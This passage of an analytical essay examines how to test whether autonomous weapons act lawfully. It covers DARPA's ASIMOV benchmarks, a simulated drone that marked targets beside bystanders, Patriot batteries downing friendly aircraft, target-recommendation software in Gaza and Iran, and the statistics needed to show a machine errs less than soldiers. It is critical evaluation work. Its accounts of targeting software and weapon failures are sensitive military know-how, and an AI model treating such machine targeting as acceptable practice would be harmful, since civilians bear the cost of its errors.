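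The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even at low difficulty. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone evidently recognised bystanders well enough, so the fault lay mainly in how it used that information. None of the conditions for marking that the paper lists concerns bystanders. The team had written a simple program that did not account for them, and the test revealed the omission. A careful reader of the code could have found it too, but a buyer who looked only at the rate of completed missions would have been pleased with this drone. A test that missed such a fault would be useless. A coded prohibition like those in Arkin's ethical governor might fix most of the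 problem. The next round of tests would then be more informative, because the result would depend on whether the drone detected the bystanders every time.

Two details weaken the finding slightly. First, the lowest factor sets the rating, so a "low difficulty" scene needs only one easy factor, and some of those scenes may have been crowded. Second, marking a target is not the same as attacking it. IHL allows a scout to report an enemy radar with civilians beside it, and whether anyone may then strike the radar depends on the weapon and the expected harm. The attribute is therefore closer to a cautious rule of engagement than to the law. A human scout with the same orders might well have marked the same radars. No people took part, so the result shows that the drone fell short of its testers' rule, but not whether it did worse than a soldier would have.

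### Fog and moral difficulty

All four factors in the example with rain, fog and altitude make a vehicle harder to see, but they don't make it harder to decide what to do once the drone has seen it. This makes it unclear what "ethical difficulty" means. Diller and colleagues also use a five-step scale of "ethical tension", and their illustrations again concern visibility. Finding an object in an open field on a clear day is a 1, and finding it in a cluttered place in the rain is a 5.

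There is a good argument for including bad weather in an ethical readiness score. Soldiers shot the girls carrying sickles because they misperceived them, and fog makes it harder to meet the duty to verify a target. A commander who sends a drone out in weather that blinds it makes a moral mistake as well as a technical one.

But a scale built from such factors ranks some ethically hard cases below easier ones. If an enemy radar stood on the roof of a school at noon in perfect weather, with children in the yard, the vehicle table would rate identifying the truck that brought it there at 10. That case is hard because of the children, whom every camera can see. A lone tank in an empty desert, seen from 6,000 metres through rain and fog at dusk, would rate close to 100, although its crew are the only people nearby who could be harmed.

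DARPA seems to have had the first kind of difficulty in mind. Its invitation says the aim is to learn how weapons reason about complex engagements, not to measure how well they detect and classify objects. It suggests making scenarios harder with deception, changed rules of engagement and civilians close to the target.

Diller and colleagues offer the weather table only as a basic example, and users can replace its factors. Their own experiment varied the number and closeness of civilians. Their system can also swap the drone's camera for a feed of correct labels. If testers flew every mission once with the camera and once with the labels, the failures that remained with the labels would be failures of judgement. The paper does not report this comparison, which would answer the question much better than an argument about what to call the scale.

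The simulator's perfect labels have the same limit as the facts that Arkin's team supplied to its governor. Someone entered which people in the simulation are civilians, but on a real road there may be no one who knows.

The designers acknowledge other gaps. Diller and colleagues write that simulation cannot measure whether a drone's physical kill switch works or how well the drone resists enemy tampering. They also found it laborious to break principles down into things that can be observed, which requires people who know both robotics and the military task. DARPA concedes that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up. Estimating how well error rates in a simulator predict error rates in combat is a separate statistical problem.

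### Letting the simulation set the weights

A weapon may do well on one ethical measure and badly on another, so someone has to decide how much each measure counts. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried to have a program calculate these weights. They work at the University of New South Wales, one of the seven contractors, and the US Defense Department paid for part of the research. In their plan, people design the ethical measures before the simulation and choose among a few options after it, because nobody could judge each of the thousands of decisions made during it. The paper assumes that someone has already found good measures, which is the task ASIMOV exists to do.

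Their example compares two scenarios in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection (the military advantage of engaging) and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. The researchers used 1,200 numbers drawn from a distribution in place of simulation results. They then calculated the weights in three ways and ranked the scenarios by weighted total.

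| How the program sets the weights | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By how evenly each attribute's variation is spread over the scenarios | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| By the same quantity, compared with the other attribute | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| By how far the variation departs from an expert's figures | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first two methods give a higher score to using the weapon in Scenario 1, and the third gives a higher score to using it in Scenario 2. The ranking reverses when the weight of proportionality passes 7/13, or about 0.54, so which scenario ranks higher depends on the choice of formula.

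Akay and colleagues take the flip as a sign that human judgement matters. It does, but this formula handles it oddly, giving more weight to the attribute on which the expert and the simulation disagree more. For proportionality, the expert divided 100% between the two scenarios as 10 and 90, while the simulated variation divided as 20 and 80. The two sets of figures were closer for force protection, so proportionality gets a weight of 0.93. If the expert had also said 20 and 80 for proportionality, its weight would have been zero.

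The reasoning behind the other two methods is also uncomfortable. Akay and colleagues suggest that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they should count for less, because they no longer help to tell the scenarios apart. This does harm when a commander could call off the operation, though not when the only choice is between two equally bloody plans. They add that a weapon could derive its own weights in this way before deciding whether to fire. That would be reckless, at least until someone had tested the resulting decisions, because proportionality's weight depends so heavily on the formula.

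### Critics and defenders

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects to this whole approach. "Ethics doesn't quite work that way. It isn't quantitative," he told The New Republic. He thinks developing moral character is nothing like practising chess a billion times, because people do it over a lifetime by making poor decisions and learning from them.

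He is probably right about character, and a program that claimed to measure a drone's character would deserve the criticism. But most of what REBAR records is simpler, such as whether a drone marked a target with bystanders nearby. Anyone can count such events, just as an army can count its soldiers' breaches of the law without measuring their character. Combining the counts into a single "ethical" score is a problem because the score also depends on someone's decisions about what to count, how to rate the fog and which failures may cancel out.

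Rebecca Crootof, a professor at the University of Richmond and visiting scholar at DARPA, defends the programme by saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. She does not say that DARPA believes one can. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales project, says in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that the international debate has stayed "at a level of generality", and that his team wants to evaluate particular systems. The REBAR result supports him, because a drone's engineers can act on the finding that it marks targets next to bystanders much sooner than people can settle whether autonomous weapons endanger civilians.

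A philosopher from a rejected team complained that DARPA was paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. Asaro was less shocked because he thinks arms companies decide such things anyway. As safeguards, DARPA has a government team check the contractors' benchmarks and an outside group advise on ethics and law, and it says the work will be public and the tools open to everyone. Kitware's team graded its own drone, but it published a failing score. A company trying to win a contract would have a stronger motive to choose factors that raise its score, and REBAR lets users adjust the factors.

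Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who had also applied for a contract, fears that soldiers will say, "I killed this guy because the computer told me to." A readiness score could make this worse by giving soldiers a certificate to cite in their defense. It could also make responsibility harder to avoid. After the REBAR paper, a commander who sent that particular drone into a town could hardly claim that nobody had warned of the danger. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether commanders see the separate results or only a total.

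### Putting people on the same range

An army could learn much more about the comparative standard from ASIMOV if people flew the same missions. Human decisions can be scored. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a separate training program at West Point in which cadets decide which tasks to give to an autonomous weapon and which to soldiers. A statistical model gives each choice an "ethical score", which is the model's confidence that the choice complies with the law of war, and shows which features of the situation affected the score most. The cadets' scores and a drone's readiness level are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

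REBAR could score humans and machines on the same scale. Researchers could give drone operators the same 215 configurations, orders and camera images as the machines, and have the same program mark their passes and failures. The operators would know they were in a simulator, but this would matter less for them than for infantry at a checkpoint, because they already work in front of a screen.

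## Evidence from weapons used in war

Armies have already used machines to select or recommend targets in combat. Some, such as missile-defence batteries, can classify a target and fire at it themselves. Israel's software in Gaza and the American software in the 2026 Iran war only recommended targets, and people decided what to attack. The record of such software is therefore evidence of how people behave when a machine does part of the work, and doesn't show how a machine would behave if it chose alone.

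### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and in automatic mode it can launch without a further order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and probably stopped every one. They also fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

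One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Tornado carried a device that answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly. The device had failed, probably because it lost power, and the Tornado's crew did not know. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot's computer compared its flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them. A symbol on the battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide. They received no answer to the radio challenge, so they launched, and both men in the Tornado died.

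The soldiers had followed their rules of engagement. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted radio challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

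This was a real case of the problem with Robot B in the checkpoint example. The computer applied its criteria correctly and the crew obeyed their orders, but the target was still the wrong one. The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which supports Arkin's argument that a robot can risk waiting. But an army that programmed an unmanned battery to wait would have to be willing to lose an expensive radar, and the troops it protects, whenever the target really was a missile.

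The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, which a Patriot shot down on 2 April after the computer reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, the soldiers had kept their launchers on standby. When the warning appeared, an officer ordered them to make the launchers ready. This removed the last safeguard, perhaps without the officer meaning to order an attack, because the system was in automatic mode and fired without a further order.

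### How often the Patriots were wrong

The error rate depends greatly on what one counts as a chance to make a mistake. The table uses the Defense Science Board's figures for the 30 days of the campaign.

| What counts as a chance to make a mistake | Number | Share that ended in an attack on a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on missiles or aircraft | 11 | 18% |
| Flights by friendly aircraft | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
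| Possible sightings of a friendly aircraft by a battery | Millions | About 1 in a million, or less |

Even the figure of 11 is uncertain, because it is the sum of the two mistaken attacks and the nine on ballistic missiles, but the Board's list of briefings mentions at least 15 volleys.

An advocate could accurately quote the bottom row and an opponent the top row, but both figures are misleading. The 18% understates the batteries' reliability because it leaves out every time a battery correctly held fire. The bottom row overstates it because most of those sightings were easy. An aircraft flying level with a working transponder was unlikely to be mistaken for a missile. The useful figure would be how often the batteries fired on friendly aircraft that flew towards them and gave no radio reply. Neither official account gives the number of such aircraft, so the rate is unknown, but it may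 have been alarmingly high.

The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a computer that mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will produce about as many false alarms as true ones. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Americans and British controlled the skies, he said, so nearly any aircraft was "either ours or British". The soldiers could have known this too, but they had learned to trust the screen. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

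People made the reverse mistake in the same campaign, when the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they took for an enemy one. That makes two wrong attacks by Patriots and one by an aircrew, but the difference doesn't show that aircrews were twice as careful, because nobody counted how often they considered attacking a radar and decided not to.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

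Human operators choose the targets for most of the attack drones called autonomous in Ukraine. An operator flies the drone by camera and marks a target on the screen. Software then keeps the drone on course for the last stretch, where Russian jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

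This is a large military gain, but a hit rate measures how often drones reach what the operator marked. If the operator marked a farmer's van, a hit is worse than a miss. With better guidance, fewer drones probably crash into something else on the way, which would benefit civilians near the front. I know of no published count of those crashes.

Letting the software find the target is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was speaking to Military Times, in an article carried by Air Force Times in March 2026. He thought automatic targeting would work well in a massive offensive, when the enemy is in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, and Matviyuk said this was to protect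 civilians. These are manufacturers' statements about their own products, though Matviyuk had little commercial reason to say that his software misses most targets.

Some drones may already have been used as autonomous weapons. In 2023 New Scientist reported that another Ukrainian developer, Saker, said its Scout drone could find and attack 64 types of Russian military equipment by itself, and that soldiers had used this ability on a small scale. Saker gave no figures for how often the drone attacked the wrong target.

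The available data on civilian harm do not separate self-guiding drones from piloted ones. United Nations monitors found that in January 2025 short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine than any other weapon. Most such drones have a pilot who watches through a camera. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone crews around Kherson had deliberately hunted civilians, and it called these killings crimes against humanity. Those crews could see their targets clearly and were in no immediate danger from them. The attacks show that human control alone does not guarantee the protection of civilians, but they are not evidence that robots would behave better, since an army that orders such attacks could give the same orders to a robot.

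The war in Ukraine could provide more evidence about surrender than about any other subject. Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. In a well-documented case near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to the drone above him, its operators dropped him a note, and he followed the drone to Ukrainian lines. People both recognised his surrender and decided to accept it. If a drone has locked on to a soldier and lost its radio link, its operators cannot call it off when he drops his rifle in the last few seconds. The attack will stop only if the drone's own software recognises that he is surrendering. Robot C in the checkpoint example failed in this way. Both armies must hold a great deal of video of soldiers raising their hands to drones, but neither has released a count of how many tried to surrender and how many of them died.

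### Israel's target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli system called Lavender. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, using signs such as phone records and shared chat groups. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

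According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that 90% were linked to an armed group. The army then let its officers treat the list almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man.

If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The sample was a few hundred names, and if it was 300, the true number could quite easily be between about 2,400 and 5,000. The officers said the mistakes included police, rescue workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who used a militant's former phone. A person can also be "linked" to an armed group without being someone IHL allows an army to attack, so the share of unlawful targets could be higher than 10%.

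The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of every strike. The two accounts differ mainly on how officers used the list. If they spent only 20 seconds on each name, the list's 10% error rate is close to the error rate of the attacks, whereas a real examination of each name could have removed errors before an attack.

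Nobody has published the error rate for Israeli analysts who build a target list by hand, so we could not tell whether the software made things worse even if its 10% error rate were firmly established. Much of the killing also followed from commanders' choices. Abraham's sources said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and preferred to bomb such men at home. Under those orders, attacks based on a perfect list would still have killed members of thousands of families. Lavender was also not an autonomous weapon, so its use in Gaza did not test how such weapons behave.

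### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the image-recognition project whose accuracy tests appear above. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. People still approved the strikes. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed plans of attack with suitable munitions.

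On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, although suspicion had immediately fallen on AI. According to these sources, the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that American analysts had built over decades. The analysts either missed the changes in the satellite pictures or failed to enter the school in the database. Reviewers checked the targets a day or two before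 the attack, but had little reason to doubt the list unless they compared new pictures with old ones. The sources thought AI would be unlikely to make this error.

Current software could probably have found a school with a website if someone had used it to look. But the sources did not know whether anyone had requested a computer comparison of the images, so that check may never have happened. An autonomous missile with the same coordinates and no instruction to verify them would have hit the same building.

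A more damaging explanation came in July. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development software displayed those warnings. If this is true, the software did better than the officials on the decisive point by flagging the old intelligence, but they were free to disregard it. Arkin's ethical governor would have worked differently, because it could block any target that nobody had verified for several years unless an officer deliberately overrode it. Such a rule is easy to code, but it would also have held up lawful strikes, and only the Pentagon knows how many.

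O'Connor, summarising the press reports, adds over-reliance on AI to the list of causes. This is compatible with old data and ignored warnings, since a system that produces targets faster leaves less time to check each one. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets had become "exceedingly small". It is less clear whether Maven or the commanders caused the hurry. Accounts of Maven's role also differ. Air Force Times reported that Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications, whereas Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents.

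A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says that the experts considered the school the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile. This fits the theory of outdated intelligence, because someone can aim at a school believing it is a barracks. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, quotes the mission's finding that the Americans failed "to do everything feasible to verify" the target, as the duty of precautions requires. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The White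 House and the State Department rejected the findings.

The American investigation had reached a preliminary finding of American responsibility by 11 March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which cites the New York Times. An official told the television station KEYT that investigators had submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and that the delay since then reflected failures going back years. In May the head of Central Command told Congress that the explosion "correlated" with an American strike. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know what Maven displayed about the school, who saw it, or what they did next.

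The Minab attack is strong evidence that a fast targeting process can fail badly. But people compiled the target list, reviewed it and ordered the attack, so it did not test an autonomous weapon.

### Why these records do not give an error rate

Secrecy limits the evidence. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot study but classified the full report. Armies have reason to keep such details secret, because an enemy who knew which flight paths cause Patriot errors could exploit them. But outsiders therefore learn mostly about the failures that journalists or allies uncover, and almost nothing about cases in which a machine correctly did not attack.

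The number of engagements is also missing. If Minab had been the only wrongful strike among the first 13,000, the rate would be very low, but nobody has published an assessment of the other 12,999. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, so there were hardly any strikes without it in the same war to use as a comparison. An analyst would have to use strikes from an earlier war, with different targets, weapons and orders.

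Armies also send robots and soldiers to different places, and this alone can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose a drone patrols an abandoned strip of the front where 1% of the people are civilians. It attacks everyone it sees, so about 1% of its victims are civilians. Soldiers in a town meet 500 fighters and 500 civilians. They attack all the fighters and wrongly attack 25 civilians, so nearly 5% of their victims are civilians. By this measure the drone's record looks almost five times better, although it doesn't distinguish civilians from fighters and the soldiers spared 95% of the civilians they met.

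Casualty counts are often disputed. For Minab, O'Connor gives 156 dead, the Associated Press cites Iranian state media for 168, and KEYT cites the same media for 168 children and 14 adults. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike the same day on a sports hall in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, but Central Command denies carrying it out, and an army's error rate leaves out strikes the army does not admit.

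In Gaza the disagreement is over how many of the dead were fighters. In 2025 the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. Those figures would mean that 83% of the dead were civilians. Israeli officials had publicly claimed about 20,000 dead fighters, which would put the civilian share at 62%, and the military said the reported figures were wrong. A system's apparent accuracy could change greatly depending on which count of fighters an analyst used.

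Even with perfect counts, someone would have to decide who or what was at fault for each death. The inquiry into the loss of the Tornado identified eight groups of contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the crew's training, the aircraft's faulty transponder and the planning of its route. Classifying the case as machine error rather than human error makes autonomy look worse. I think it is more sensible to compare whole arrangements, such as a battery in automatic mode and a battery whose crew must confirm each launch, and to count every wrongful death against the arrangement under which it occurred.

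### What armies could record

Larry Lewis, whose study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan appears above, also briefed the Patriot panel. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. He said that armies that do not assess the effects of their strikes cannot tell whether their tools help. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that, shortly before the war, the US defence secretary cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

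An incident repository like the one proposed in the United States would collect failures, but an error rate also needs the engagements that went well. For every engagement, by soldiers as well as machines, an army would need to keep:

- what the sensors showed, and what the software concluded from it;
- who or what chose the target, and how long any human review took;
- whether the attack went ahead, and if not, who or what stopped it;
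- the conditions, including the weather, the number of civilians nearby and the danger to the force;
- who the target turned out to be, as judged by people outside the unit that attacked;
- any attempt to surrender, and what happened to the person.

The army could keep the details secret and let independent inspectors publish the totals. Inspectors would need access to the sites or to witnesses, because drone video can mislead them in the same way it misled the crew.

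Armies could also run targeting software alongside human drone crews. The software would receive the same video and record when it would have fired, but it would not be connected to a weapon. Its decisions could then be compared with the crew's for the same place, weather and people, without anyone dying from its mistakes. Investigators would still struggle to identify many of the people whom both left alone, but they could start with the cases in which the crew and the software disagreed.

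## How much testing the better-than-human claim would need

If an army ran targeting software in the background alongside its drone crews, it could count the mistakes each made on the same scenes. The time needed depends mainly on how rare the mistakes are, and nobody knows how often soldiers make them. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack a civilian in 1 of every 1,000 engagements. That rate is invented, as are the robot error rates and the mission and strike figures in these calculations, but the formulas are standard, and anyone with better numbers can substitute them.

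### Trials without a mistake

The simplest test gives the robot a fixed number of engagements and fails it if it wrongly attacks anyone. If the robot's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot exactly as bad as the soldiers, p is 0.001, and the chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

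Statisticians round this off as the "rule of three". After n trials with no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. About 3,000 error-free trials would therefore show that the robot errs less often than the soldiers.

A determined army could manage 3,000 trials, but most good robots would fail the test. A robot that errs half as often as the soldiers has a 22% chance of finishing without a mistake. Testers can allow a few mistakes if they add enough trials to compensate. In every row of this table, a robot no better than the soldiers has a 5% chance of passing.

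| Wrongful attacks allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a robot with half the soldiers' error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

The army has to choose a row of the table before the test starts and keep to it. If a developer can retake the 3,000-trial test after every failure, a robot that is no better than the soldiers has a better-than-even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

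### Measuring the soldiers too

The table treats the soldiers' rate as a known number. In reality the army would have to estimate it from a sample, and the sample could be lucky or unlucky. For a comparison of two measured groups, the usual formula for the number of engagements in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the soldiers' error rate and p₂ is the robot's. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits the risk of finding a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ at 0.001 and p₂ at 0.0005, the test needs about 47,000 engagements by soldiers and another 47,000 by the robot. On average, the soldiers would make 47 wrongful attacks and the robot 23 or 24.

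American forces made about 13,500 strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Each group would need three and a half times that many decisions, but these would accumulate faster than strikes because they would include decisions to hold fire.

The larger the robot's advantage, the fewer engagements the test would need. Each group would need about 353,000 if the robot erred 20% less often than the soldiers, but about 10,600 if it erred 90% less often. The test would also be smaller if the soldiers made more errors. If they erred once in 100 engagements and the robot half as often, 4,700 in each group would be enough. The claim is therefore hardest to prove when the robot is compared with careful soldiers, and a mistaken claim would also do the most damage in that case.

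The comparative standard requires only that the robot do at least as well as people. A statistical test of this claim requires a margin, the amount by which the robot could be worse and still pass. If the army accepted a margin of half the soldiers' error rate, and the robot actually erred half as often as soldiers, about 11,800 engagements in each group would be enough. But someone would have to sign a document saying that up to 50% more wrongful attacks than soldiers make would have been acceptable.

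### Copies of one program

All of these figures assume that each engagement is a fresh, independent trial. A robot that misreads the local style of dress at nine in the morning will probably misread it at ten. Statisticians allow for such clusters by multiplying the sample by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of engagements in a mission and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two engagements on the same mission. With 100 engagements per mission and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the 47,000 engagements in each group become about 280,000. A mission of 100 engagements then carries as much information as 17 independent ones.

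Making each mission longer would barely reduce the number of missions needed. The 280,000 engagements amount to 2,800 missions per group, and if each mission were ten times as long, the army would still need about 2,400. It has to collect data from more separate missions, in different places and with different people in view.

Soldiers' mistakes cluster too, because a whole platoon may act on the same bad briefing. But platoons differ in training, experience and temperament, whereas every robot in a fleet may run the same program. A fault in that program can affect every mission at once. The formula does not account for this because it treats missions as independent. If the software mistakes a crutch for a rifle, 100,000 engagements without anyone on crutches will not reveal the fault.

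### From the test range to combat

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the usual military readiness scale misses this kind of failure. A prototype scores 7 out of 9 if it works in a demonstration under operational conditions, but it can still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The paper says testers may need "thousands of simulated sorties or test cases" to build statistical confidence. Thousands would be enough for the error-free test, but not for a comparison with good soldiers unless the robot were far better than they are.

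Even a huge number of trials can fail to reveal a robot's errors if the test range leaves out situations that occur in combat. Suppose 95% of real engagements resemble the range, where the robot never errs, and 5% involve something the designers did not think of, where it wrongly attacks one time in ten. The robot could pass a million trials on the range, yet in combat it would wrongly attack in 5 of every 1,000 engagements, five times the soldiers' rate.

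Engineers can do far less testing if they choose cases well. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method that replaces billions of miles of driving with 118 selected situations, each 15 seconds long. It weights each pass or failure to estimate an accident rate. The situations total about half an hour of driving, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of cases and weights. For ordinary traffic, researchers can base both on records of how people drive. There is no comparable record for war of how often, for example, a man with a shovel stands beside a man with a rifle, and the enemy can change how often this happens from one week to the next.

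Enemy adaptation is the hardest part to test. Once fighters learn that a drone ignores people carrying farm tools, some will carry farm tools. The drone's makers may then loosen the rule against attacking such people, which puts farmers at risk. Fighters can fool soldiers the same way, so an army should test drones and soldiers in the same months, against opponents who have had time to study both.

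The robot also changes. Browne and Bailey warn that retraining on new data can make a system unready after it has passed its tests. If an army issued a new version every month, a year's trial of 47,000 engagements would test each version in only about 3,900. The army could pool the results, but an average over twelve versions could hide a bad one. Freezing the software would keep the evidence valid, but known faults would remain while the enemy learned to exploit them.

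### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best example of a better-than-human claim that researchers have tested outside the laboratory. In 2016 it looked nearly impossible to prove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that:

- cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than people's;
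- they would need 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate of that size to within 20%;
- they would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that their death rate was 20% lower.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They noted that even these figures were optimistic, because they had treated the human rate as known.

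Ten years later, the evidence on injuries is strong. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, and no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. Waymo provided the mileage and has published the work as its own research, but outsiders have since reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below the human rate.

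Insurance claims show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety equipment. The second comparison is fairer because it gives the human drivers some of the machine's advantages.

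By June 2026 Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million miles, and the company reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 against an expected 58. Waymo still considers the mileage too low to judge deaths separately, so RAND's warning holds for deaths. Researchers got an answer on injuries much sooner because injuries are more common and the gap was far larger than 20%. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had already noted that minor collisions are common enough to show moderate to large differences after 6.1 million miles.

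### How large a margin the cars needed

The gap was also large enough that Waymo looks much safer than human drivers on either of two very different human baselines. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, while Teoh's team used police records from the wider urban area. A car with 2 injury crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 70% lower than people's by Waymo's baseline and 57% higher by Teoh's. Road-safety researchers have police files and mileage data and can still differ fivefold about one city, so an army should expect at least as much trouble setting a baseline for soldiers.

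Some of driverless cars' apparent safety advantage has nothing to do with how they drive. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more serious crashes of driverless cars with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and in 66% of the human drivers'. About 42% of that gap arose because many driverless cars had nobody inside. A robot weapon has no crew either, so if an army counted all casualties per engagement, the robot would look safer partly because it had nobody aboard to be hurt. The army should count harm to civilians separately.

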